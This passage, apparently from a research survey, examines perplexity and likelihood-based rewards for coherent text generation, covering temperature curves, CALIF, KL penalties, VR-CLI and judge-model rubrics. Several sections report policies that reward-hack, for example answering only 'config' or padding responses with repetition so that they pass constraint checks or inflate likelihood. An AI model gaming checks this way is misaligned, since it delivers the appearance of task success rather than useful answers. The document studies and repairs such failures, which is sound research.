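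However, a metric can rank these programs last without measuring coherence, because most of their output isn't grammatical. One of the six metrics compresses text and uses at most the previous two and a half characters as context, so it couldn't detect a contradiction between two paragraphs.

The judge models read pairs of complete samples and chose the better one or declared a tie. Three of the four judges rated every program below every trained model. The phrase bank came closest, with a rating of 1404 from GPT-5.4 Nano, 25 points below the lowest-rated trained model. The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, declared a tie in 93% of its comparisons, usually because it judged both texts to be bad, and its ratings hardly differed across the programs and trained models.

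Perplexity was much more useful when Franca and Tong left the four programs out. Among the 12 trained models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron's, compared with 0.46 when the programs were included. The correlation was 0 in the study of carrots and other subjects, but that study looked at a different kind of bad text. Its methods often made models repeat a word, which lowers perplexity, while the weaker diffusion models mostly wrote garbled sentences, which raise it. Perplexity can therefore be a good guide for one set of generators and a bad one for another, and it can stop being a good guide for a policy as the policy is trained.

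To check the judges, nine people made 300 usable comparisons among texts from the trained models and human text. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with Nemotron's. But they saw only the first 35 words of each text, roughly a twentieth of a full sample, which is too little to show whether the text contradicts itself or loses its purpose. Each source appeared in just 41 to 49 comparisons, so small differences mean little. People rated two of the models, ELF-M and Plaid, above the human text, which may be due to chance or to the short excerpts. The study supports using Nemotron to judge local fluency, but doesn't establish whether it judges whole texts well.

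### Temperature and perplexity curves

A developer can also lower generative perplexity without changing the model. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how predictable the model's choices are, shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely. This reduces both entropy and perplexity.

Pynadath and colleagues show that if the divergence from the scorer stays the same and the entropy falls by δ nats per token, generative perplexity is multiplied by e^(−δ). A fall of 0.3 nats would lower a perplexity of 20 to about 15, even though the generator matches the scorer no more closely. When they compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, changing the temperature by 0.1 or less was enough to reverse the ranking. None of the settings produced obviously repetitive text, so a developer could have reported any of the rankings in good faith.

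One proposal is to replace the single score with a curve. The developer generates samples from each model at many temperatures and plots perplexity against word entropy. Readers can then compare two models at the same entropy, ideally one typical of human text. The middle half of the human passages had a word entropy between 5.37 and 5.55. Duo had the lowest perplexity of the three models at the human level of entropy, but CANDI had the highest entropy at the human level of perplexity, about 17.5. The curves therefore don't always identify a single best model, but they do prevent a developer from making a model look better through the choice of temperature.

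The curves also may not show real improvements. Models trained for 50,000 steps had almost the same curves as models trained for a million. Pynadath and colleagues say this could reflect a limit of such small models or of perplexity as a measure.

Their method assumes that the scorer is a good stand-in for human text, that generative perplexity correctly ranks how well the scorer predicts each model's samples, and that word entropy ranks models in the same order as their true entropy. They defend the last assumption by arguing that word entropy approximates an upper limit on the true entropy per token. But a higher limit does not guarantee a higher true entropy. Periodic-400 has a lower perplexity and a higher word entropy than Plaid, so the method would rank it closer to the scorer, yet its true entropy is 0 and its divergence from the scorer is about 3,000 nats per text. The curves are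 a fair way to compare ordinary models at different temperatures, but they do not guard against a generator that has learned to exploit both perplexity and word entropy.

### Dividing diversity by perplexity

Another repair is the combined score from *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, mentioned earlier. Its full formula is

score = (distinct word pairs)² / log perplexity

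Distinct word pairs is the share of adjacent word pairs in a text that are different from one another, so it is 1 if no pair repeats. Squaring it penalizes repetition more heavily. The paper applies the score to short explanations of why a program approved a loan, including a repetitive list of factors and a connected account of the decision.

The paper also contains a deliberately meaningless explanation, "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". The last column below shows the result of putting each text's values into the formula. For the shuffled account, the calculation assumes that the share of distinct pairs stays at about 0.92, since moving whole sentences changes only the pairs where sentences meet.

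| Explanation | Distinct word pairs | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected account | 0.92 | 15.10 | 0.31 |
| Meaningless text | 0.94 | 17.37 | 0.31 |
| Connected account, sentences shuffled | 0.92 | 22.89 | 0.27 |
| Repetitive list | 0.62 | 4.65 | 0.25 |

The formula corrects the bias toward repetition. Perplexity alone ranks the list far ahead, but the new score ranks it last. The new score would also give Periodic-400 a low score, about 0.05, because that text has only 400 distinct pairs in 1,024 tokens.

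The meaningless text gets practically the same score as the real explanation because the formula measures only fluency and variety, and the meaningless text has both. Shuffling the sentences of the connected account raises its perplexity and so lowers its score, but the shuffled version still scores higher than a list whose sentences are in a sensible order.

The corrected score still barely penalizes contradictions. In the earlier example of a 400-token text, a contradiction raised the average surprisal from 3.00 to 3.05 nats. With 0.92 distinct pairs in both versions, the corrected score would fall from 0.282 to 0.278. If the second half of the text repeated the first, the share of distinct pairs would drop to about 0.46 and the score to 0.13. Training a policy on this score would therefore discourage repetition much more strongly than contradiction.

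## Training on likelihood: what goes wrong and two repairs

Beam search and word-frequency programs show which texts a scorer rates as most probable, but a policy trained on likelihood might never produce them, because it starts as a competent model and is usually trained on other rewards too. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* and measured both the likelihood and the quality of its answers.

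### A reward for constraints and its missing term

The policy had to answer a request while obeying constraints that a program can check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) gives the examples of answering only with yes or no and using the word "abracadabra" at least three times. Its benchmark, IFBench, adds such constraints to ordinary requests. The checking program can count words and numbers, but it doesn't check whether the response answers the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro, told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three judge models gave this response an average of 2.00 out of 10. They gave the same model 9.33 when it answered the request without the constraint.

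Training on the check makes the problem worse. The usual reward is the share of a prompt's constraints that the response satisfies. When Yoon and colleagues trained models on this reward, one model, asked to define four musical forms with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, learned to print only the four names with "!?!?" between them. The complete response to another prompt, which required explaining what a piece of code does without using any word more than five times, was "config".

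Yoon and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out what this reward leaves out. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

P(y | x, c) = P(c | y, x) × P(y | x) / P(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the most probable response to the full prompt is the one that maximises

log P(c | y, x) + log P(y | x)

The checking program measures the first term, which is high when the response satisfies the constraints. The reward omits the second term, the probability of the response given the request alone. "Config" satisfies the constraint but is a very unlikely explanation of a piece of code.

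For the second term, Yoon and colleagues used ℓ(y), the average log-likelihood per token under a frozen copy of the starting model, which is given the request without the constraints. This is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so ℓ is a fluency reward and the frozen copy is its scorer.

The argument from Bayes' rule has two weaknesses as a guide to training. Under it, the best response is the single most probable one, but the most probable text is often bad. The argument also supports maximizing the total log-likelihood, which falls with every added token, rather than the average, which doesn't penalize length in this way.

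### The direct bonus and likelihood inflation

The simplest remedy adds the missing term to the reward:

r_direct = r_constraints + α × exp(ℓ(y)), with α = 0.1

The exponential turns ℓ into 1 divided by the perplexity, so the bonus lies between 0 and 0.1. A response that satisfies no constraint gets no bonus. Yoon and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-1.7B on this reward and on several alternatives. The judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the answers' quality from 1 to 10. The last three rows of the table are for CALIF, the repair described below.

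| Training reward | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without its lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without its upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

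With the direct bonus, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so perplexity fell from about 4.5 to 2.0. Quality fell by half, to below the level produced by training on constraints alone. The policy had learned to repeat itself. The share of adjacent token pairs that were distinct fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Multiplying these shares by the average lengths gives roughly 345 different pairs in a typical response before training and 300 afterwards, even though responses became three and a half times as long. Yoon and colleagues call the effect likelihood inflation.

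The bonus was tiny. It grew from about 0.022 to 0.051 during training, while satisfying all the constraints earned 1. Its influence probably comes from the training method, GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, here eight. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula that GRPO uses to decide how strongly to reinforce each response:

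advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all eight responses satisfy the same constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies differences of a hundredth of a point until they count as much as satisfying a constraint does in another group.

Longer responses helped the policy raise its average log-probability. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens late in a response have higher log-probabilities than early ones, because the model grows more confident as the text goes on. A longer response therefore tends to have a better average even before it repeats anything. The policy's responses averaged 1,677 tokens against a limit of 2,048, which suggests that many reached the limit. Laban and colleagues had blocked this route in the Summary Loop by penalising any repeated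 three-word sequence.

Training with the bonus improved the average log-likelihood per token but not the total. Multiplying this average by the mean response length gives a total of roughly −730 for the starting model and −1,140 for the model trained with the bonus, so the repetitive responses were less probable as complete texts. The total would also have been a poor reward. The 106-token responses in the fifth row of the table have a total of about −720, close to that of the starting model's full answers, but the judge gave them a score of 2.16.

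### CALIF: a band of acceptable likelihood

The first repair keeps the likelihood term but stops rewarding increases in it. Before training, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) has the starting model write two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The frozen copy then scores both responses given the request alone. The constrained response's score is the lower limit, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained response's score is the upper limit, ℓ₁.

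During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

- **Below ℓ₀**, the response gets the constraint reward and no bonus. It fits the request less well than the starting model's own attempt did.
- **From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁**, it gets the constraint reward plus a fixed bonus of 0.1, provided that it satisfies at least one constraint.
- **Above ℓ₁**, it gets 0, whatever constraints it satisfies. It is more predictable than a natural answer to the request.

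Suppose the limits for some prompt are −1.8 and −0.9, and a response satisfies two of four constraints. Its reward is 0.5 if its average log-likelihood is −2.5, 0.6 if it is −1.2, and 0 if it is −0.6. Moving from −1.2 to −1.0 doesn't change the reward, so inside the band the policy isn't rewarded for becoming more predictable. Sometimes the constrained response is the more probable of the two, and there is no band. CALIF then gives the constraint reward up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

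Yoon and colleagues show how three models responded when asked to explain relativistic speed and end every sentence with an emoji. The starting model wrote a string of short statements, repeating the point that mass increases with speed, and the judge gave it 5. The model trained on constraints alone got 2 for one vague sentence about objects moving near the speed of light, followed by "Every sentence ends with an emoji". The CALIF model got 7 for a connected explanation that covered time slowing, length contracting and the use of particle accelerators. It also had the highest average log-likelihood, at −0.84, against −1.25 and −5.05 for the other two. Within the normal range, then, a higher likelihood can go with a better answer.

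The main experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning stage before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. On average across these five settings, training on constraints alone raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised satisfaction less, to 34.64%, but kept quality at 4.59. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two methods' responses in pairs, CALIF won 78% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

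CALIF therefore gave up more than half of the possible gain in constraint satisfaction, although some of that gain was worth little. When training on constraints alone turned a failed check into a pass, the answer lost an average of 2.05 quality points, compared with 0.28 under CALIF. On three other benchmarks, which also score the content of responses, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on constraints alone did so in 14.

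Both limits were necessary. Without the lower limit, the policy went back to very short answers that satisfied the constraints but contained little information. Removing the upper limit raised the log-likelihood to −1.21 and the length to 780 tokens, while quality fell to 3.51. Every response above ℓ₀ then received the same bonus, so higher likelihood brought no extra reward. The likelihood may have risen anyway because a response far above the lower limit is in no danger of losing the bonus.

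The upper limit is also rather strict. It comes from one random response, so a second unconstrained response from the same model would have about an even chance of exceeding it, and CALIF would give that ordinary answer a reward of 0. Responses that obey constraints usually have lower likelihoods, so this happens less often in training, but it may explain part of the lost constraint satisfaction. Yoon and colleagues also estimated the limits from eight responses of each kind, and the results hardly changed whether they then made the band narrower or wider.

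An alternative reward gave the same bonus to responses that a judge model rated above average. CALIF did better than this alternative on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Training with the stronger of two judges produced slightly higher quality, which is to be expected because the reward uses the same rating instructions as the final test.

A band around average likelihood removes the incentive to repeat, but the reward still depends on an average. In the earlier example of a 400-token text, a contradiction changed the average by 0.05 nats. A response in the middle of a band from −1.8 to −0.9 could contain several such contradictions and keep its full bonus. A response could also land inside the band by combining an overly predictable passage with a garbled one. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. The judge's instructions cover helpfulness,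 relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, but don't mention whether the parts of an answer fit together.

### The KL penalty and its different optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already contained a likelihood term that does not reward collapse. In this method, people compare samples, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from each score:

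R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π the policy, ρ the model before training, and β the weight of the penalty. Splitting the logarithm shows what the penalty contains:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + β log ρ(y | x) − β log π(y | x)

The middle term is a fluency reward scored by the starting model. The last term rewards the policy for writing texts to which the policy itself gave a low probability. Its average over samples is β times the policy's entropy, so it rewards variety. The two terms together average −β × KL(π‖ρ), which can't exceed 0 and reaches 0 only when the policy matches the starting model exactly. Higher entropy worsens a generator's generative perplexity, and this formula cancels that effect.

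In the previous section's example of four one-token texts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a generator that always wrote the first text had the best possible perplexity. The KL penalty for that generator is 0.92β, and it is zero for a generator that matches all four probabilities.

When r is not constant, the best policy reweights the starting model:

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

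If the third text gets a reward of 1, the others get 0 and β is 0.5, the best policy writes the third text 65% of the time. The other three share the rest in their original proportions of 4 to 3 to 1. Likewise, if the reward model gives a contradictory text and a coherent one the same score, the best policy keeps the starting model's odds between them, so the penalty preserves the starting model's coherence but does not add to it.

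Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the continuation with the most positive or most descriptive style, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. After training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. In a separate test, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. As the trained model moved further from the original model, its reward rose and its samples became less natural. The continuations were only 24 tokens long, so the evidence concerns coherence over a sentence or two.

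In its original form, this penalty is less diluted by length than a fluency reward is, because Ziegler and colleagues penalised the total log-ratio without dividing it by the number of tokens. Suppose training made a policy equally likely to write the coherent and contradictory texts from the earlier example, which differ by 20 nats under the scorer. The penalty would then be 20β larger for the contradictory text, however long it was. But the version of GRPO that Yang and colleagues describe averages the penalty over each response's tokens, which reduces the difference to 0.05β in a 400-token text.

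The weight of the KL penalty, β, is hard to choose. Yoon and colleagues trained with a β of 0.001, which was too small to prevent empty answers or likelihood inflation. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on constraints alone with larger values. At 0.05, quality stayed at its starting level of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. CALIF reached 28.78% at nearly the same quality, and it still worked without the KL penalty.

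The difference may be partly because the KL penalty compares the policy with a model whose prompt includes the constraints, while CALIF scores the response given only the request. Some developers now omit the penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective with a KL term, then sets its weight, β, to 0, following other recent work on rule-based rewards.

### VR-CLI: scoring a real next chapter

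The second repair changes the text given to the scorer. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. They scored each plan by how much it helped another model predict the chapter the novelist wrote, a reward they call VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement).

They bought 30 books published in or after 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them, and used 22 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The books average 139,000 tokens, and the training set contains 1,004 chapters. For each chapter, the planner receives an outline of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, descriptions of the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter to be written. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. The story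 generator, a frozen copy of the model from before training, uses the plan to write the chapter.

The reward does not involve the generated chapter. If x is the story information, a the plan and y the novelist's chapter, the generator computes the perplexity of y with and without the plan:

I = [1 − perplexity(y | x, a) / perplexity(y | x)] × 100

I is the percentage by which the plan lowers the perplexity of the real chapter. The policy's reward depends on it in steps:

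| Reduction in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to less than 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to less than 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

For example, if a plan lowers the perplexity from 12.00 to 11.82, I is 1.5 and the reward is 0.9. The thresholds are low because plans have only a small effect. Before training, the average plan from Qwen 2.5 7B made the real chapter slightly harder to predict, with an I of −0.06. Gurung and Lapata found that rewarding small improvements kept training steady early on, when large ones were rare.

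A 2% reduction in perplexity is only 0.02 nats per token, and in a fluency reward, ordinary differences in word choice would hide it. VR-CLI takes both measurements on the same chapter, so rare names and unusual words affect both and largely cancel out. This in effect makes the reward a matched-pair test like those in CoherenceGym, where even a small difference is informative.

It also removes the benefit of repetition. The policy cannot make the novelist's chapter more repetitive, and repeating a sentence in the plan gives the generator little new information about what the novelist wrote. After training, 33.2% of the words in the generated chapters were unique, compared with 32.7% without a plan. Gurung and Lapata also trained the generator to imitate the real chapters directly. Its output was so repetitive that they cut off the worst loops before showing it to readers, and even then only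 23.7% of the words were unique.

People who work in creative writing compared pairs of chapters from the test books. The table gives the estimated probability that a reader prefers a chapter written from a trained plan.

| Criterion | Against no plan | Against an untrained plan | Against the imitation-trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% | 84.2% |
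| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% | 88.9% |
| Development | 52.9% | 66.7% | 89.5% |
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% | 89.5% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% | 89.5% |

The overall result favours trained plans. The plot and character rows matter most for macro-level coherence, because they record whether readers thought events moved the story forward logically and characters stayed consistent. In those rows, trained plans did no better than no plan. However, each column rests on 20 comparisons, and the results are not very consistent. On plot, untrained plans beat no plan with a probability of 72.2% and trained plans beat untrained ones with a probability of 62.5%, so trained plans should have beaten no plan by a wide margin.

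The reduction in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences over 60 comparisons, so it contains some information about quality, but not much. The pattern in the table may arise because a plan can lower a chapter's perplexity in many ways. Mentioning the right setting or suggesting the right tone makes many words slightly easier to predict, while working out why a character would lie may affect only a few. The reward still averages over every token of the chapter, so it may favour help with setting and tone over help with motive.

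### Other rewards based on reference answers

The same idea works for questions with a known answer. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer, the known answer replaces the policy's, and the reward rises with the probability of the known answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities as the reward, because a product depends too much on single tokens. Suppose a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and a different line of reasoning raises the first to 0.05. The geometric mean, which is 1 divided by the perplexity, rises from 0.18 to 0.32, while the ordinary mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score that the answer gets without any reasoning. On seven benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way averaged 53.6, against 52.6 for one trained with rules that check the answer.

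*NOVER* (2025) uses the perplexity of the reference answer and adjusts it for the length of the reasoning:

P = exp[average surprisal of the answer / N], where N = 1 + log(number of reasoning tokens)

A lower P earns a higher reward, so the adjustment can itself encourage long reasoning. With an average surprisal of 1 nat, P is 2.72 after one reasoning token and 1.20 after 100, even if those 100 tokens didn't help.

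In early versions of *NOVER*, training failed in two opposite ways. Some runs produced very long, garbled reasoning. In others, the policy almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the name of the academic subject. Three changes made training stable for more than 200,000 steps. The scorer now follows the policy gradually, a second reward favours reasoning that is both shorter and more helpful than other attempts, and a response in the wrong format receives no reward. Keeping the scored text fixed removes one incentive to repeat, but the policy can still exploit other parts of the formula.

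*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on two models with 3 billion parameters. On mathematics problems with short answers, all of them worked about as well as checking the answer. When Llama 3.2 3B chose its most probable answer, its success rate on the MATH benchmark was 42.7% after training with a correctness check, 43.3% with the log-probability of the reference answer and 44.2% with that answer's plain probability.

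Plain probability gives the policy nothing to learn from when answers are long, because the probability of reproducing a whole proof word for word is practically zero. At the starting model's average of −1.29 nats per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Log-probability still distinguishes better reasoning from worse, and training on it lowered the perplexity of the reference proofs under Qwen 2.5 3B from 3.27 to 2.77. But imitating the proofs without any reasoning also gave 2.77, and the model trained on log-probability had nearly stopped reasoning. Its reasoning shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, all of them formatting.

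Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter reasoning tended to coincide with a higher log-probability for the reference answer, which would explain why training initially favoured brevity. A stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning long but made the results worse, as did a penalty for short reasoning. They note that earlier work did surpass imitation on long answers, after training for about ten times as long.

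These results seem to conflict with those of Gurung and Lapata, whose trained plans did help. In VR-CLI the generator stays frozen, so only the plan can improve the prediction. In the 2026 comparison, the model that reasons also learns the reference answers directly, so it can raise their probability without reasoning. This may not be the whole explanation, because when Kwiatkowski and colleagues first taught the model to write answers after a reasoning stage, the reasoning stayed long but the final performance still only matched imitation. The two studies also used different tests. Gurung and Lapata asked readers, while the comparison used the likelihood of the proofs. Measured by likelihood, the trained plans had a small effect too, lowering the perplexity of the real chapters by 0.6% to 1.7%, depending on the genre.

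*GeneralThinker* (2026) supplements a right-or-wrong verifier with the log-likelihood of the reference answer, so that two wrong attempts can receive different scores.

### When many continuations would be good

The reward treats the reference text as the target, though it is only one acceptable answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that probability rewards agree with human labels better than two kinds of verifier do, but still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. The problem is worse in fiction, because another acceptable chapter may share almost nothing with the real one. Suppose a mother confesses to her son in the real chapter, but a plan has her lie to him in a way that suits her character and leads to a better ending. The plan makes the real chapter harder to predict, so it earns 0, the same reward as an incoherent plan. VR-CLI reduces this problem by giving the planner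 a synopsis of the real chapter, which settles the main events in advance. The planner therefore learns to develop a given plot but gets little practice at choosing one.

The shape of the reward also affects whether a policy learns to write specific plans. Suppose a character is equally likely to confess or lie, and only this choice matters. A plan that commits to one outcome gives the novelist's version a probability of 0.9 if the plan is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. A plan that leaves the outcome open gives it 0.5. With a log-probability reward, the specific plan averages −1.20 and the vague one −0.69, so the policy learns to be vague. The thresholds in VR-CLI reverse this preference. The vague plan receives 0 because it improves nothing, and a wrong specific plan also receives 0, but a right one can receive up to 1.

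A reference reward also requires a reference text, so it can't be computed for the next chapter of an unfinished book. The novelists' text was a good standard to train towards, since Gurung and Lapata showed readers some of the real chapters in an early trial and the readers almost always preferred them to the generated ones.

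## Rewards that judge the text as a whole

VR-CLI needs a chapter that a novelist has already written. Without one, a developer has to compute the reward from the generated text itself, and a reward for macro-level coherence has to depend on how the parts of the text relate. In 2018, two groups built such scores by training small networks on damaged text. Most of the recent work uses a language model to judge the text instead.

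### Learning coherence from damaged text

Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, trained a network on sentence order and used its score as a reward. The generator received a higher reward for text in the correct order than for text in reverse order. It wrote more coherent and less repetitive text than generators trained only to imitate human writing or rewarded with commonly used scores. Cho and colleagues, in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, objected that reversal is only one way to disorder a paragraph. Five sentences have 119 wrong orders, and a reward based only on reversal may not penalize the other 118.

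Their own design used two scorers, trained on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and business reviews from Yelp. The coherence scorer takes the first five sentences of a review, S, and a candidate for the next five, T. It turns each group into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The cohesion scorer does the same for two neighbouring sentences, but also takes word order into account, because "they explain everything to you" follows naturally from a sentence about hotel staff and "you explain everything to them" does not.

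Each real pair competed with three kinds of negative example. For the coherence scorer, these were the sentences of another review, the correct sentences in shuffled order, and another review's sentences in shuffled order. The cohesion scorer had matching examples, with the words of a sentence shuffled instead. Training pushed the score of the real pair above a weighted average of the negative scores. The reward for a generated continuation was then

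R = D(S, T_generated) − average of D(S, T_negative)

where D is the scorer's output and the average serves as the baseline. The cohesion reward used the mean over all neighbouring pairs, and the two rewards counted equally. Cho and colleagues also continued the imitation training throughout, to keep the sentences grammatical.

One of their examples shows why two scorers are useful. A review complains about an overpriced hotel with a shared bathroom. Its real continuation, about uncomfortable beds and incompetent staff, had a coherence score of 0.37. A continuation from another review, which praises the clean rooms, scored −0.20. The cohesion scores within the two continuations were nearly the same, averaging 0.04 and 0.03, because the sentences from the positive review fit each other well enough, even though they don't fit the complaint they follow.

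However, the scorer may have learned more about topic and mood than about order. For each pair, only one negative example kept the right sentences and changed just their order. In a batch of 32 reviews, for instance, the other 62 negatives would all contain sentences from the wrong review.

The effect on the generator was modest. In a comparison of 200 TripAdvisor samples, crowd workers found the trained generator more coherent in 37.2% of judgments and the imitation-only generator more coherent in 31.8%, with the rest neutral. They found real reviews more coherent than the trained generator's by 39.7% to 29.0%, but this comparison is biased towards the human text because the researchers removed raters who chose the machine's version too often. The only reward-trained version the raters saw used both rewards, so the coherence scorer's separate effect is unknown.

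### Judging stories by a rubric

A judge model doesn't need artificial negative examples. The developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language. In the basic version of the method, the judge reads the text with the whole rubric and returns one number between 0 and 1. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compared this fixed-rubric reward with their own method. Their main policy was Qwen3-4B, which wrote short stories of up to 1,024 tokens.

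In the new method, the policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so a story that beats five gets 0.71. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. It adds plot coherence, which covers logical consistency and cause and effect, at step 100, and another criterion every 100 steps after that until there are 13. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

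The reason for separating the criteria resembles the argument about averaging in perplexity. If one verdict covers 13 equally weighted criteria, good dialogue and atmosphere can outweigh a story's incoherence. Motwani and colleagues show that when the comparisons are close, an overall verdict contains about α² times as much statistical information about a criterion of weight α as a comparison on that criterion alone. With 13 equal weights, that is about 1/169 as much. Their schedule doesn't eliminate this dilution entirely, since the weight of plot coherence falls from 1/2 when it is introduced to 1/24 in the last stage.

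The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model's stories to those of the starting model on FictionBench, a set of fiction prompts.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, one score per story | 57.5% |
| Fixed rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, one score per story | 55.7% |
| Criteria added gradually, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% |
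| The same, with a KL penalty | 50.5% |

Most of the gain comes from comparing stories in pairs. The order of the criteria mattered little. Three random orders gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%, which doesn't suggest that a policy must learn coherence before style. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

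The measured improvement depended on which model was the judge. On another writing benchmark, the average rubric score rose from 45.4 to 50.1 with GPT-5.2 as judge but fell from 40.8 to 40.0 with Claude 4.5 Opus. The trained model's stories still won 59.2% of the direct comparisons judged by Claude.

### A reward model that reasons before it chooses

Motwani and colleagues also derive how much a policy can gain from a judge. Take two texts written for the same prompt. Let Δ be the difference in their true quality and q the probability that the judge picks the better one. Keeping the judge's choice, instead of a text at random, improves quality on average by

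gain = average of |Δ| × (q − ½)

If the texts differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. A small training step improves the policy in proportion to this gain. The policy doesn't improve if the judge is right only half the time, and it gets worse if the judge is right less often than that.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, tried to raise q for stories. Their reward model takes the character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of the next part and two candidate continuations. It writes an analysis of both continuations' coherence, originality and emotional effect before choosing one.

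Professional screenwriters had marked the better story in more than 4,000 pairs, without giving reasons. To supply the reasons, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair twice, once with the stories in each order, and kept about 1,400 pairs for which both answers matched the screenwriter's. They first trained the reward model to imitate these analyses. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others for which several commercial models agreed, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

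The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs. A conventional reward model of the same size, which outputs a score with no analysis, agreed on 54.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge without special training, agreed on 62.0%. By the formula above, the new model is more than four times as far above chance as the conventional one, so a policy could learn correspondingly more from the new model.

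Li and colleagues also used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories. They picked one story in each group at random as a reference and gave each of the others a reward of 1 if the reward model judged it better than the reference, or −1 if not. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to those it wrote before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1%. Its stories also won 62.7% of comparisons with those of a model trained in the same way on the conventional reward model's scores.

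The screenwriters were choosing the better story overall, though, so agreement with them doesn't show that the model recognises incoherence, and it still disagrees with them on almost a third of pairs. The written analysis is also limited evidence, because it may not reflect how the model reached its score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 examination of judge models, points out that the studies it discusses did not check this for such explanations. The training examples were also short, at up to 2,000 characters, which leaves little room for the kind of contradiction that can arise between distant chapters of a novel.

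### Checking a chapter against the story so far

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, describe a system that writes stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words one chapter at a time. It keeps structured notes on each character's current situation, the events that have happened, and the plot threads that remain unresolved, such as an unanswered question. It writes each new chapter using the outline and these notes, and it can look up earlier chapters when it needs the exact wording.

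The notes reduce contradictions even without training. Wan and Chen asked a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to list contradictions in 100,000-word stories written by a related model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judge found 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words when the writer used the system and 11.8 when it used a running summary instead.

A smaller experiment turned the system into a training task for Qwen3.5-4B. The policy writes a chapter and updates the notes, and three judges score the result between 0 and 1. C measures the chapter's consistency with earlier chapters, Q its writing quality and S the accuracy of the updated notes. If the chapter's length is within 20% of its target, the reward is

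R = C/4 + Q/4 + S/2

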